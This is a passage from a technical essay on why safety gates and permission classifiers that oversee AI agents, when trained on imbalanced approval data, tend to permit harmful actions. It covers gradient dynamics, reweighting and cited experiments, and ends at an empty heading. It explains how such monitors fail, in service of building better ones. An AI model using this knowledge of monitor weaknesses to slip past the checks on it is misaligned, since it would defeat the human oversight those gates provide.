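Balance-GRPO multiplies each training update by two factors. The first is N/(2n), where N is the number of examples in the batch and n is the number with the same label. In a batch of 75 safe and 25 unsafe examples, safe ones get a factor of 0.67 and unsafe ones a factor of 2. The second factor gives extra weight to whichever class the gate currently judges less accurately, in proportion to the accuracy gap. This extra weight shrinks as the gap closes, whereas fixed weights continue to favor the same class.

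The fixed weights and the extra safe examples mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. The gate now did worse on unsafe cases than on safe ones, and overall accuracy barely changed. Balance-GRPO may have done somewhat better. On 100 separate agent runs that people had checked by hand, it was accurate on 76% of safe runs and 88% of unsafe ones, compared with 68% and 82% for standard GRPO. But there were only 50 runs of each kind, so those gains amount to four safe runs and three unsafe ones.

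StepGuard's over-declining could be the reverse of any of the three states, because these figures come only from test cases. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) provides a clearer example of over-declining. When the harmless examples used for reinforcement learning resembled those from the earlier fine-tuning, the guard earned a nearly perfect training reward but became less accurate on harmless test inputs. It learned its training permits but failed to generalize from them, which is the reverse of state (b).

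### What determines the direction

A gate trained from a permissive model can end up biased towards declining. StepGuard and AgentDoG were both built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and both reversed its permissive bias. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, AgentDoG caught 98.8% of unsafe cases but also declined 73.5% of safe ones. By contrast, TS-Guard, the agent guard that Mou and colleagues trained, leaned mildly towards permitting, with a decline recall of 74.7% and a false-decline rate of 5.6%.

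Changing only the training labels can greatly change a gate's behaviour, as happened with the mislabelled hints in Chen and Le's memory experiment. A two-answer version of their gate wrongly deleted 38 of the 41 hinted-at facts when its training labels approved every such deletion, and 17 when it was trained on the annotators' majority labels.

The effect of the class proportions is harder to isolate. Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement-learning examples that were three-quarters safe in one experiment and three-quarters unsafe in another. The two F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are correct, differed by only 1.9 points, and weighting by class count reduced the difference to 0.7. However, a ratio of three to one is far milder than the 32 to one in Claude Code's approval records, and these runs began with a gate that had already learned from balanced data.

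Noyan's permission classifier faced a larger imbalance in the opposite direction, and granted about 2.4 of the fifteen permissions per task on average. Noyan multiplied the loss on needed permissions by up to ten to offset the imbalance. The classifier did not come close to collapsing in either direction, as the share of tasks with each kind of error shows.

| Classifier | Granted a permission too many | Withheld a needed permission |
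|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier (RoBERTa-large) | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted with six examples | 42% | 11% |
| Simple model based on word frequencies | 33% | 43% |

There is no matching run without the weights, so it is unclear whether they helped. Noyan attributes some of the simple model's apparent safety to a tendency to grant little, but the fine-tuned classifier made fewer errors of both kinds. Its remaining errors don't look like state (c). Moving from the strictest cutoffs to the most lenient reduced the share of tasks missing a permission only from 27% to 16%, while the severity-weighted risk from surplus permissions more than doubled, from 0.42 to 0.97. Results on the training tasks would be needed to tell whether the classifier was in state (a) or (b) for the permissions it got wrong.

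*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested proportions much closer to those a gate would face. It used sequences of shell commands that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and gave the methods no labels. A developer with a large log of agent actions and no confirmed declines would be in a similar position. Most of the methods searched a language model's internal activations for a direction that might separate safe commands from malicious ones.

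Each method's score is how often it rated a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the data were safe, no method that used those data scored above 0.75. The only method to do better ignored them and learned from labelled examples of an easier task. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

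In a parallel test on solutions to mathematics problems, one-sided data hurt two of the methods only when every training solution was right. Compared with training on half right and half wrong solutions, they did significantly worse when every solution was right and about as well or better when every solution was wrong. Both tests measured ranking, so the shell-command results show that a misplaced threshold was not the whole problem there, but neither test can show whether a gate with a particular threshold would permit everything. States (a) and (b) don't strictly apply, since there were no labels to fit.

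Setting a threshold to limit false alarms can turn a model that overrates the danger of ordinary text into a gate that lets most harmful requests through. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) includes a guard trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. The harmless examples were all safe requests containing an alarming word, so the training set had no ordinary text. The guard gave 7–11% of ordinary chat prompts a score close to 1, its most dangerous rating. Calibration on ordinary chat prompts pushed the threshold up to 0.9995, and at that level the guard caught only 40% of harmful requests, and 18% on outside test sets. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful requests but bring back the false alarms, because the guard scored some ordinary prompts as high as the harmful ones.

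## Why training learns to permit first, and when it stays there

A gate in state (a), which permits even the training examples labelled "decline", may be partway through training or at the end. Gradient descent on imbalanced data usually takes a gate through a stage where it permits everything. A permissive basin is a region of parameter values where the gate permits everything and which it leaves slowly or not at all. A short calculation shows that a linear gate leaves slowly. Larger gates can stay there permanently, but only under particular conditions.

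### The first steps teach the base rate

A logistic gate computes its score from a request's features x as s = w·x + b, where the weights w and the bias b are its parameters. Let d be the share of declines in the training data and p the gate's current probability of permit. Each permit again pushes the score up with force 1 − p, and each decline pushes it down with force p. If the parameters start at zero, p is 50% for every request, so all examples push equally hard. If d is 1%, there are 99 pushes up for each push down.

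Most of these pushes act on the same parameters. Requests to a gate share features such as their format and the tools they call, so their feature vectors have a large component in common. A step along that component raises every score, including those of dangerous actions. The scores rise until the pushes balance, when p equals the share of permits, 1 − d. At that point the gate has learned almost nothing except the base rate, and it gives every request a score of about log((1 − d)/d), or 4.6 when 1% of requests are declined.

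The force that remains on the weights is what will eventually separate good actions from bad ones. Permits make up 1 − d of the data and each pushes with a force of d, towards their mean features μ_P. Declines make up d of the data and each pushes with a force of 1 − d, away from their mean features μ_D. The total is

(1 − d)·d·μ_P − d·(1 − d)·μ_D = d(1 − d)(μ_P − μ_D).

The common component cancels out of the difference between the means. The factor d(1 − d) is 0.25 when the classes are equal in size and 0.0099 when the split is 99 to 1, about 25 times smaller. Giving the two classes equal total weight in the loss would restore it to 0.25.

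The force is weak, but it is zero only if the two class means are identical. Wherever it is not zero, a nearby point has a lower loss. The loss of a logistic gate is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. For a linear gate whose class means differ, training is therefore slow around always-permit, but always-permit is not a minimum.

An invented example shows how slow it can be. Each request has two features. The first is always 10, and the second is +1 for acceptable actions and −1 for bad ones. Gradient descent starts from zero and uses the whole dataset at each step, with a step size of 0.01.

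| Share of declines | d(1 − d) | Steps until the gate declines bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | about 1,000 |
| 3% | 0.029 | about 4,500 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | about 16,500 |

When 1% of the training examples are declines, the gate's probability of permit passes 98% for every request in fewer than 100 steps. The average loss drops from 0.69 to about 0.06 while the gate still permits every bad action. More than 90% of the possible improvement in the loss comes before the gate declines anything, so a developer watching the loss curve could easily conclude that training had finished.

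### When the loss on declines rises

Learning the base rate makes the gate worse at declining before it gets better. To see when this happens, split the gradient into a part from the permits, g_P, and a part from the declines, g_D. Let α be the angle between them and C the length of g_P divided by the length of g_D. A small step of size η against the combined gradient changes the loss on the declines by about

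−η|g_D|²(1 + C cos α).

The loss on declines falls only if 1 + C cos α is positive. Early in training, C is roughly the imbalance ratio. If the two gradients have equal length, the condition holds for any angle α below 180°. At an imbalance of 60 to 1, it holds only if α is less than about 91°. In the invented example, α starts at 169° because both classes act mainly on the common component, in opposite directions. Even a slight imbalance then raises the loss on declines.

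In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023) call the resulting loss of accuracy on the rare class the "minority initial drop". Their theorem assumes that each class's loss changes smoothly and at a limited rate. If the angle condition also holds at every step, gradient descent brings each class's gradient towards zero. Without that condition, each class's loss may not decrease steadily, even when the losses are convex.

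In an experiment with image classes imbalanced 60 to 1, recall on the common class rose to 100% within the first pass through the data, and recall on the rare class fell to zero. The researchers compared ordinary gradient descent with a version that rescales the two class gradients to the same length before adding them. The rescaled version avoided the drop, and after about 200 passes it had done better than ordinary gradient descent did at any point in 3,500. The result held across several networks and datasets, always with balanced test sets.

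Most gates train on small random batches instead of the whole dataset, which adds a second problem. If declines make up 3% of requests, a batch of 128 contains about four on average. If they make up 1%, more than a quarter of batches contain none. A gradient computed from a few examples points in a partly random direction, and rescaling its length doesn't correct the direction. Francazi and colleagues calculate that the useful part of a class's rescaled step shrinks by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples of that class in the batch. In their experiments with small batches, rescaling alone no longer prevented the drop, but putting equal numbers of both classes in every batch did.

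The condition depends on the ratio of the gradients, not the number of examples. A class that is harder to learn can produce a larger gradient than its size suggests, and the ratio changes during training. A gate can therefore show the same drop even when the classes are the same size, and a correction based on class counts may fit the start of training but not later stages.

### Most of the parameter space favours the majority

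The angle condition describes one step at a time. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) ask how much of the parameter space has the same bias. They write the loss as a majority part plus a minority part, and define the majority-training zone as the set of parameter values where a small step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority part. For a permission gate, the majority part is the loss on the permits.

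The theorem confines the rest of the space to small balls around the points where the gradient of the majority loss is zero. Each ball has radius 2τ/δ, where τ is an upper limit on the gradient and curvature of the minority loss, and δ is a lower limit on the curvature of the majority loss near those points. Halving the radius halves a ball's volume once for every parameter, so in a model with a million parameters the balls occupy almost none of the space. Training from a random point will therefore almost certainly begin by reducing the majority loss.

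The theorem requires τ to be less than δ/8, and an ordinary permission gate is unlikely to meet this condition. Without weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, the loss on permits alone has no minimum, because a higher bias always lowers it. With a typical weight decay of 0.0005, δ is about 0.0005 in any direction that the data don't constrain, so τ would have to be below about 0.00006. But when a gate confidently permits everything, the declines have a gradient of about 0.03, assuming they make up 3% of the examples and the features have length 1, which is about 500 times that limit.

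The experiments are better evidence for a gate. Bachoc and colleagues cut one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, to between 1% and 80% of its normal size. At 1%, ResNet-18, a common image network, misclassified almost all of the rare class's training images for about 60 passes through the data. The table gives the extra training the rare class needed to reach 90% training accuracy, as a percentage of the time overall accuracy took to reach 90%.

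| Network | Parameters | Rare class at 1% | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% |

At 80% there was no delay. The delay was generally shorter in larger networks, though each figure is an average of only three runs. The networks eventually learned the rare class, which suggests that training had slowed rather than become stuck.

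On a task with a 3% minority, the researchers first trained ResNet-18 on the majority alone, then switched to the full loss. After the switch, the parameters moved by only about 0.6% of their total length, but this took 469 passes through the data. The paper also proves that this kind of move takes at least (1/Λ) log(1/ε) time, where Λ is the largest curvature of the loss and ε is the fraction of the distance still to cover. This minimum doesn't depend directly on the imbalance, so the case for a longer delay with rarer classes rests on the experiments and the d(1 − d) calculation.

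The delay matters most if a developer stops training as soon as overall accuracy looks good. On the same task, one run stopped after 100 passes, when overall accuracy passed 99%, and another stopped after 140, when accuracy on the minority class reached 99%. If declines make up 3% of a permission gate's training data, training with any overall accuracy target up to 97% could stop before the gate has declined a single action.

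### Starting points and optimizers

A network can favour one class before any training. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, passed photographs of cats and dogs through untrained networks. One design used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. With most random settings of its weights, it put almost all the images in one of the two classes. A design with tanh, which gives both positive and negative values, and average pooling usually split them about evenly.

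The bias comes from the same kind of common component that slows a logistic gate. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the feature vectors of different inputs point partly in the same direction. Random output weights turn this shared component into a fixed advantage for one class, which can outweigh the differences between inputs. The proof assumes very wide networks, random inputs and zero bias terms. In the experiments, the effect also appeared with real images and with an untrained output layer on top of a pretrained network, a common way to build a classifier. Greater depth amplified the bias but didn't cause it.

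This initial bias favours a class at random, so it can't explain why gates trained on approvals would consistently lean towards permit, but it can affect how long the first phase lasts. On balanced data, networks with a stronger initial bias took longer to lose it. On imbalanced data, a gate that starts by declining everything would probably reverse quickly, because almost all of its examples would push scores up. A gate that starts by permitting everything is already close to the base rate. The same is true of a gate built from a language model that already tends to permit, as Qwen3-4B-Instruct did in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

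The choice of optimizer has a clearer effect. Adam, which is widely used to train language models, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Sign descent, a simpler relative, ignores gradient size and moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, so a gradient of 0.0099 produces the same step as one of 0.25. In the invented example, sign descent with a step of 0.01 would start declining bad actions after roughly 140 steps when declines make up 10% of the examples and 260 steps when they make up 1%. Gradient descent would take 1,000 and 16,500.

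In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that, in practice, gradient descent reduced the loss on rare words more slowly than the loss on common ones. Adam and sign-based methods were less sensitive to word frequency. They reproduced the pattern in language models, image networks and linear models. They also proved that in the limit of very small steps, gradient descent is slow on rare classes and sign descent is not.

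A permission gate may benefit less from Adam than a language model does. In a language model, each rare word has its own output weights, which Adam can scale separately. A gate has one score, and the weights behind it receive gradients from both classes. The invented example favours sign descent because one weight carries all the information that separates the classes. If that information is spread over weights that also respond to the common component, random variation between batches can make Adam's divisor large and its steps small. In preliminary runs with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, Bachoc and colleagues still saw the rare group lag by a similar proportion of the training time, so Adam can speed up the whole process and still leave the rare class until last.

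### When the features carry no signal

The slow stretch becomes permanent for a linear gate if the two class means are equal. The remaining gradient is then zero, and because the loss is convex, always permitting gives the lowest loss the gate can reach. Classes with equal means can still differ. Suppose a gate's only feature is the number of files an action changes compared with what the user expected, and bad actions change either far too many or far too few. Their average could match that of the acceptable actions. A linear gate could not use this feature to lower its loss, but a gate that could learn two boundaries could separate the classes.

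A more flexible model can't tell apart identical inputs that have different labels, such as repeated instances of the command "make clean && make". If 95% of those labels are permits, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 95% probability of permit, whatever the optimizer or model size. To decline the other 5%, the gate needs either more context to distinguish them or a permit threshold above 95%, which would also decline the instances it should permit.

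### When a saturated gate stops learning

Cross-entropy loss prevents saturation from keeping a gate stuck on permit. A gate is saturated when its probability p is so close to 0 or 1 that changing the score hardly affects it. The slope of p with respect to the score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25 and is about 0.00005 at a score of 10. This slope cancels out of the loss gradient, so a request that should be declined but has a score of 10 still gets a gradient of almost 1 pushing its score down. Learning is weak at the base rate because of the small number of declines, not saturation.

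Other training objectives don't have this protection. With half the squared error as the loss, the force on a decline is p²(1 − p), which is also about 0.00005 at a score of 10. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. If permitting a request earns R_P and declining it earns R_D, the slope of the gate's expected reward is p(1 − p)(R_P − R_D). At p = 99.9%, a group of eight sampled verdicts has less than a 1% chance of including a decline. GRPO then usually has no reward differences to learn from, as in most of the groups in Canale's alert-filter runs.

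A gate inside a network can get stuck in the same way, because it controls which parts of the network receive a training signal. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a looped language model, which runs the same block of layers up to four times. After each pass, an exit gate outputs a probability of stopping. Training weights each pass's loss by that probability, so a pass with a low probability learns little, which tends to keep its probability low.

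Early in training, the gate often put nearly all its probability on stopping after the first pass. A penalty with strength β pulled the gate back towards using all four passes equally. The table shows runs that used a high learning rate from the start.

| β | Highest probability of stopping after one pass | Later probability | Language-model loss at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 until the run ended at step 2,267 | 2.38 |
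| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 2.36 |
| 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 2.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 2.59 |

Three of the four gates collapsed, and two of those recovered by about step 1,000. The third might have recovered with more time. In a separate run with β at 0.05, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps was enough for the gate to recover by about step 1,500. The strongest penalty prevented the collapse, but the loss was higher.

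At step 2,000, the collapsed run had almost the same loss as the two that had recovered, so Marchenko and colleagues recommend monitoring the exit probabilities directly to detect collapse. The runs show that a gate can recover after hundreds of steps at an extreme if something in the objective keeps pushing it back. They don't show how often a permission gate would recover, because the exit gate controls how much computation to use and has no labelled permits or declines.

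The exit gate also collapsed under reinforcement learning. The probability of using the last pass fell from 0.29 to about 0.03 over roughly 100 steps. In a second run, the researchers stopped the reward signal from changing the exit probabilities, and the last-pass probability stayed between 0.28 and 0.31. They also changed several other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

A gate can stay constant without being saturated. In *When Adaptation Fails*, Fang, Zhang and Wang (2026) added gates to several methods for adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The gates were meant to adjust the learned prompts, but their outputs hardly changed during training. In one method, the gradients of the gate parameters were about 300 times smaller than those of the prompt parameters. Saturation can't explain the nearly constant outputs in the two methods where the average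 gate value was close to 0.5, because the gate function is steepest there.

Strengthening the signal didn't help much either. A learning rate 50 times higher for the gates left them nearly constant, as did a correction that cancelled the effect of the slope. Fixed and learned gates gave the same accuracy, so varying the gates may have had little benefit on this task. The reported conclusion covers only small gates on a frozen model with few training examples. A permission gate on a frozen language model could have a related problem if the model's features contain little information about whether an action is acceptable.

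### When weight decay makes permitting everything optimal

Weight decay can turn always-permit from a slow phase of training into the best available solution. Separating the classes requires larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. If there are too few declines, the reduction in loss on those examples is smaller than the added penalty.

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this effect in a simplified network. The model keeps only the last layer and replaces everything below it with features that training can choose freely, within a limit on their size. This simplification assumes that a large enough network could produce almost any features for its training examples. The model has several common classes of equal size and several rare ones. Once the imbalance ratio passes a certain value, the output weights for all the rare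 classes become identical, and the network can no longer tell those classes apart. The researchers call this minority collapse. They found the threshold numerically and proved that the weights merge as the ratio goes to infinity.

The rare classes also merged in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. On CIFAR-10, the imbalance ratio at which they merged closely matched the prediction and depended on the strength of the weight decay. A network in this state cannot reach zero training error, because it gives all the rare classes the same probability.

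Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived an exact threshold for a closely related model. Let N be the total number of examples, n the number in each rare class, λ_W the strength of the decay on the output weights and λ_H its strength on the features. The rare classes merge when

n < N²λ_Wλ_H.

They tested this by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five classes of 500 images each and five of 100. The formula predicts that the rare classes merge once √(λ_Wλ_H) passes 0.0033, and they did so at about that value. The theory was less accurate about complete collapse, where the network gives every input the same output. With three common classes and seven rare ones, it predicted complete collapse at 0.0102, but the network collapsed between 0.0086 and 0.0094.

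A permission gate has only one rare class, so its declines have nothing to merge with. Hong and Ling's threshold for imbalanced data requires at least two common and two rare classes. A result that does extend to two classes comes from Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*. Their model has features that are never negative, as ReLU produces, and no bias. With K classes, the features of a class shrink to zero when its size n satisfies

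n ≤ N² · K/(K − 1) · λ_Wλ_H.

For K = 2, the limit is 2N²λ_Wλ_H. A direct calculation gives the same answer. With two classes and features that are never negative, each class ends up with its own separate features. Let m be the size of a class's score in the correct direction. The class then contributes

(n/N) log(1 + e^(−m)) + m√(nλ_Wλ_H/2)

to the objective. Starting from m = 0, a small increase in m lowers the first term at a rate of n/(2N) and raises the second at a rate of √(nλ_Wλ_H/2). The features stay at zero if the second rate is at least as large as the first, which happens when n ≤ 2N²λ_Wλ_H.

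In a model without a bias, an action whose features are all zero scores exactly 0, a tie between permit and decline, so this gate doesn't yet permit everything. If the acceptable actions still score above 0, a slightly higher threshold would separate the two classes perfectly.

Most real gates have a bias, and adding one without weight decay changes the solution. The bias can now raise every score at no cost, so the features of the permits shrink to zero instead. The declines need features strong enough to overcome the bias. As long as those features are not zero, the score s of a decline satisfies

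1/(1 + e^(−s)) = √(N²λ_Wλ_H/(2n)).

The score is negative only if n > 2N²λ_Wλ_H, the same limit as before. With fewer declines, the gate permits them all but still ranks them below the acceptable actions. When n is N²λ_Wλ_H/(2(1 − d)²) or lower, the features of the declines disappear too, and every request gets the base-rate score. The table shows the solutions for 10,000 requests with 300 declines.

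| λ_Wλ_H | Score of acceptable actions | Score of bad actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 7.8 | −4.3 | Declines all bad actions |
| 0.000001 | 4.4 | −0.4 | Declines them narrowly |
| 0.000004 | 3.7 | 1.5 | Permits everything but ranks correctly |
| 0.000006 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Permits everything and cannot rank |

The third row is state (c) and the fourth is state (a), so stronger weight decay alone can move a gate from one to the other. The first row uses the decay settings from Dang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR. Decay would have to be more than a thousand times stronger for this gate to permit the requests labeled as declines in its training data. This margin shrinks with more data, because the model penalizes each example's features separately while it averages the loss. With the same settings and a million training requests, the gate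 would need more than 2,000 declines, or 0.2% of the data, to avoid permitting them.

A developer can't use these numbers to choose a weight decay. Most training penalizes the weights of the earlier layers and not the features themselves, so a real gate has no direct equivalent of λ_H. The image experiments that confirmed the merging threshold used ten classes, and the two-class version with a bias is a calculation that hasn't yet been tested on a trained gate. If, after a long training run, a gate still permits training examples labeled as declines, the calculation does suggest reducing the weight decay to see whether the scores separate.

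With weaker decay, the simplified model has no permissive basin that can trap training permanently. Hong and Ling show that, when there are more feature dimensions than classes, every point where the model's gradient is zero is either a best solution or a saddle, from which the loss can still be reduced. They also warn that real deep networks don't share this simple landscape. A deep gate could therefore get stuck where the simplified model would not, although the image networks in Bachoc and colleagues' experiments eventually learned their rare classes. A gate that learns its rare class has fitted its training declines and can enter the terminal phase, where reweighting has a different effect.

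## Why reweighting loses its effect on separable data, and when it does not

Reweighting helps a gate that hasn't yet learned to decline the bad actions in its training data, because it increases the weak influence those examples have on training. Once the gate classifies every training example correctly, the class weights gradually lose their effect. If that gate still permits new bad actions, which is state (b), a larger weight on declines may change very little.

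The argument for this has four premises:

1. The training data are separable.
2. The loss has an exponential tail. For an example that the gate already gets right, the loss shrinks like e^(−m), where m is the size of the score in the correct direction. Cross-entropy has such a tail.
3. Nothing in the training, such as weight decay, stops the parameters from growing.
4. Training runs long enough.

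If all four conditions hold, gradient descent moves a linear gate's boundary towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. This happens for any positive class weights.

### Why the nearest examples determine the boundary

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the unweighted version of this result for linear classifiers. On separable data, cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite parameter values, because scaling up a set of correct scores always lowers the loss. The parameters therefore grow forever, but the verdicts depend only on their direction. After t steps the parameters are

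w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The starting point doesn't affect the final direction, and neither does the step size if it is small enough. This preference for one solution among the many that fit the data is the implicit bias of gradient descent.

The exponential tail explains the preference. Suppose two examples have correct-direction scores of 1 and 2. The example scoring 1 is nearer the boundary and pushes on the parameters about 2.7 times as hard as the other. If the parameters grow tenfold, the scores become 10 and 20, and the nearer example pushes about 22,000 times as hard. Eventually only the nearest examples influence the direction.

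A class weight can't offset this growth. Multiplying e^(−m) by a weight r has the same effect as lowering m by log r, so a weight of 99 is equivalent to lowering m by 4.6, however large the scores become. That shift is large when typical scores are around 5 and very small when they are around 500. In the formula, constant weights change ρ(t) but not ŵ.

Training approaches the limit very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks like 1/log t. Halving the gap that remains after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

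The theorem treats the bias b as one more weight, attached to a feature that always equals 1. Training therefore favors a small bias as well as a wide margin, so the final boundary may not lie midway between the classes. With a permit at 5 and a decline at −1, the midpoint is 2, but training converges to a boundary at 1, again regardless of the class weights.

### A two-point example

A gate with one feature shows both the limit and how far away it is. There are N permits at x = +1 and one decline at x = −1, and the decline has weight r. The score is wx + b. With the exponential loss e^(−m), which has the same tail as cross-entropy and is easier to work with, the total loss is

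Ne^(−(w+b)) + re^(−(w−b)).

For any w, the loss is lowest when Ne^(−b) = re^(b), so b = ½ ln(N/r). The boundary is where the score equals zero, at x = −ln(N/r)/(2w). The maximum-margin boundary is at 0, midway between the two points.

With N = 99 and r = 1, the best bias is about 2.3. The decline's score is b − w, so a gate with this bias permits everything until w passes 2.3. With r = 99, the best bias is 0, so the boundary stays at 0 as w grows.

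| w | Boundary, decline weight 1 | Boundary, decline weight 99 | e^w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | −1.00 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | −0.46 | 0 | 148 |
| 10 | −0.23 | 0 | 22,000 |
| 50 | −0.046 | 0 | 5 × 10²¹ |

The two boundaries do converge, as the theorem requires, and the last column shows how long that takes. The slope of the loss shrinks like e^(−w), so each step adds less to w than the one before. e^w therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, and w grows like the logarithm of that number. Reaching w = 50 would take on the order of e^50 steps, or roughly 160 million years at a million steps per second.

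The table assumes that b has its best value for each w. Gradient descent from zero takes some time to reach that value, and in this example the gate declines the bad action from the first step. But by the time w reaches 5, the unweighted boundary is at −0.45, almost exactly the table's value.

The difference between the gates matters for new requests. The weighted gate declines a new bad action at x = −0.3 from the start, while the unweighted gate permits it until w reaches about 7.7, after a few thousand steps. If the bad action is at −0.1, the unweighted gate permits it until w reaches 23, which takes billions of steps. So although the weights have no effect in the limit, they can still matter for any realistic length of training.

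### The 2018 experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether reweighting also loses its effect in neural networks, which the linear theorem doesn't cover. In their main experiment, they trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They weighted the classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 passes through the data.

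Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. The effect then faded, and by the end the weights had no clear relation to the network's predictions. The predictions began to converge long after training accuracy had reached 100%.

The networks also tended to agree about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted versions gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting points. The first figure is somewhat inflated by comparison, because each version's label was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some random variation.

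Several variations helped to show which conditions mattered:

| Setup | Effect of the weights late in training |
|---|---|
| Standard image network | Little or none |
| With an L2 penalty, a form of weight decay | Some |
| With dropout, which randomly switches off half the units | Little or none |
| Residual network with batch normalization | Some |
| Residual network without batch normalization | Little or none |
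| Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent | Little or none |
| Wrong labels on 5% of the training images | Little or none |

The L2 result fits the theory, because the penalty keeps the parameters from growing large enough for the nearest examples to dominate. Dropout doesn't limit their size. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, is harder to explain, since the last layer's weights still grew large. Byrd and Lipton did not determine the mechanism.

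The wrong labels made no difference because the network memorized them. The real classes now overlapped, but the training data were still separable for a network of that size. Reweighting would likewise lose its effect on a gate that memorizes careless approvals.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of a permission gate, Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or some of the dogs from the training data, then weighted the loss to compensate. The network still favored the class with more examples. Copying the rare examples would probably have failed too, since copying an example r times has the same effect on the total loss as giving it a weight of r.

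They also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. The negative result held there too, but with the most extreme weights BERT's answers took more than 100 passes over the training data to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning stops well before the result applies.

### What weights change before the limit

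Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for a linear classifier on separable data, positive weights within fixed limits change neither the final direction nor the 1/log t rate at which training approaches it. But the weights affect a constant that multiplies this rate, so they may affect how close training gets to that direction in a given number of steps.

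Part of that constant measures how far the weights are from each example's share in the maximum-margin solution. In the two-point example, the single decline has half of the total share and the 99 permits split the other half. Balanced weights match those shares, so the weighted boundary starts at the right place. Xu and colleagues suggest giving more weight to examples near the boundary. Rare examples aren't always near the boundary, so weights based only on class counts may not speed up convergence.

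The result also extends to some neural networks. If a network can separate the data and the penalty on its parameters shrinks towards zero, then for any fixed set of loss weights, the margin of the best solution approaches the largest possible value. The proof requires that scaling all the parameters scales the output by a fixed power, which rules out bias terms. The result applies to the best solution of the penalized problem and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

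Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the beginning of training instead. They trained a small image network with Adam on four classes of MNIST handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common classes apart by step 40, the common classes from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had made balanced progress on all three distinctions by about step 70.

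To explain the stages, they analyzed a simplified network whose features can take any value and whose loss is the squared error. Its training splits into separate components, one for each distinction it has to learn. When the parameters start very small, the network learns each component at a time inversely proportional to that component's strength in the labels. The table gives the model's predictions for an imbalance ratio of 10, with time scaled so that the slowest unweighted component takes 1 unit.

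| Distinction | Experiment, no weights | Model, no weights | Model, square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the common classes | Step 40 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Common from rare | Step 150 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Between the rare classes | Step 183 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The model predicts the correct order of the stages and shows why weighting brings them closer together. Without weights, the gap between the first and last stages, relative to the first, grows like √R − 1 as the imbalance ratio R grows. With weights based on the square root of class size, this relative gap never exceeds about 0.41.

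A permission gate has one common class and one rare class, so only the middle row applies. With a single component, there are no stages to bring together. In the unweighted model, permits and declines reach their targets at the same time, because each request has its own adjustable features and all targets are the same size. So the model can't explain why a two-class gate learns declines late, or why weighting them would help.

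The model also fits the experiment worst in the middle row, where it puts the separation of common from rare at 43% of the total time, compared with 82% in the experiment. The model omits the component that real requests share, which lets the permits push up the scores of the declines, and this may explain the mismatch. In the earlier calculation with such a component, giving the two classes equal total weight restored the force that separates them. That calculation and the drop from step 150 to about step 70 support reweighting a two-class gate better than the four-class model does.

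### Short training runs

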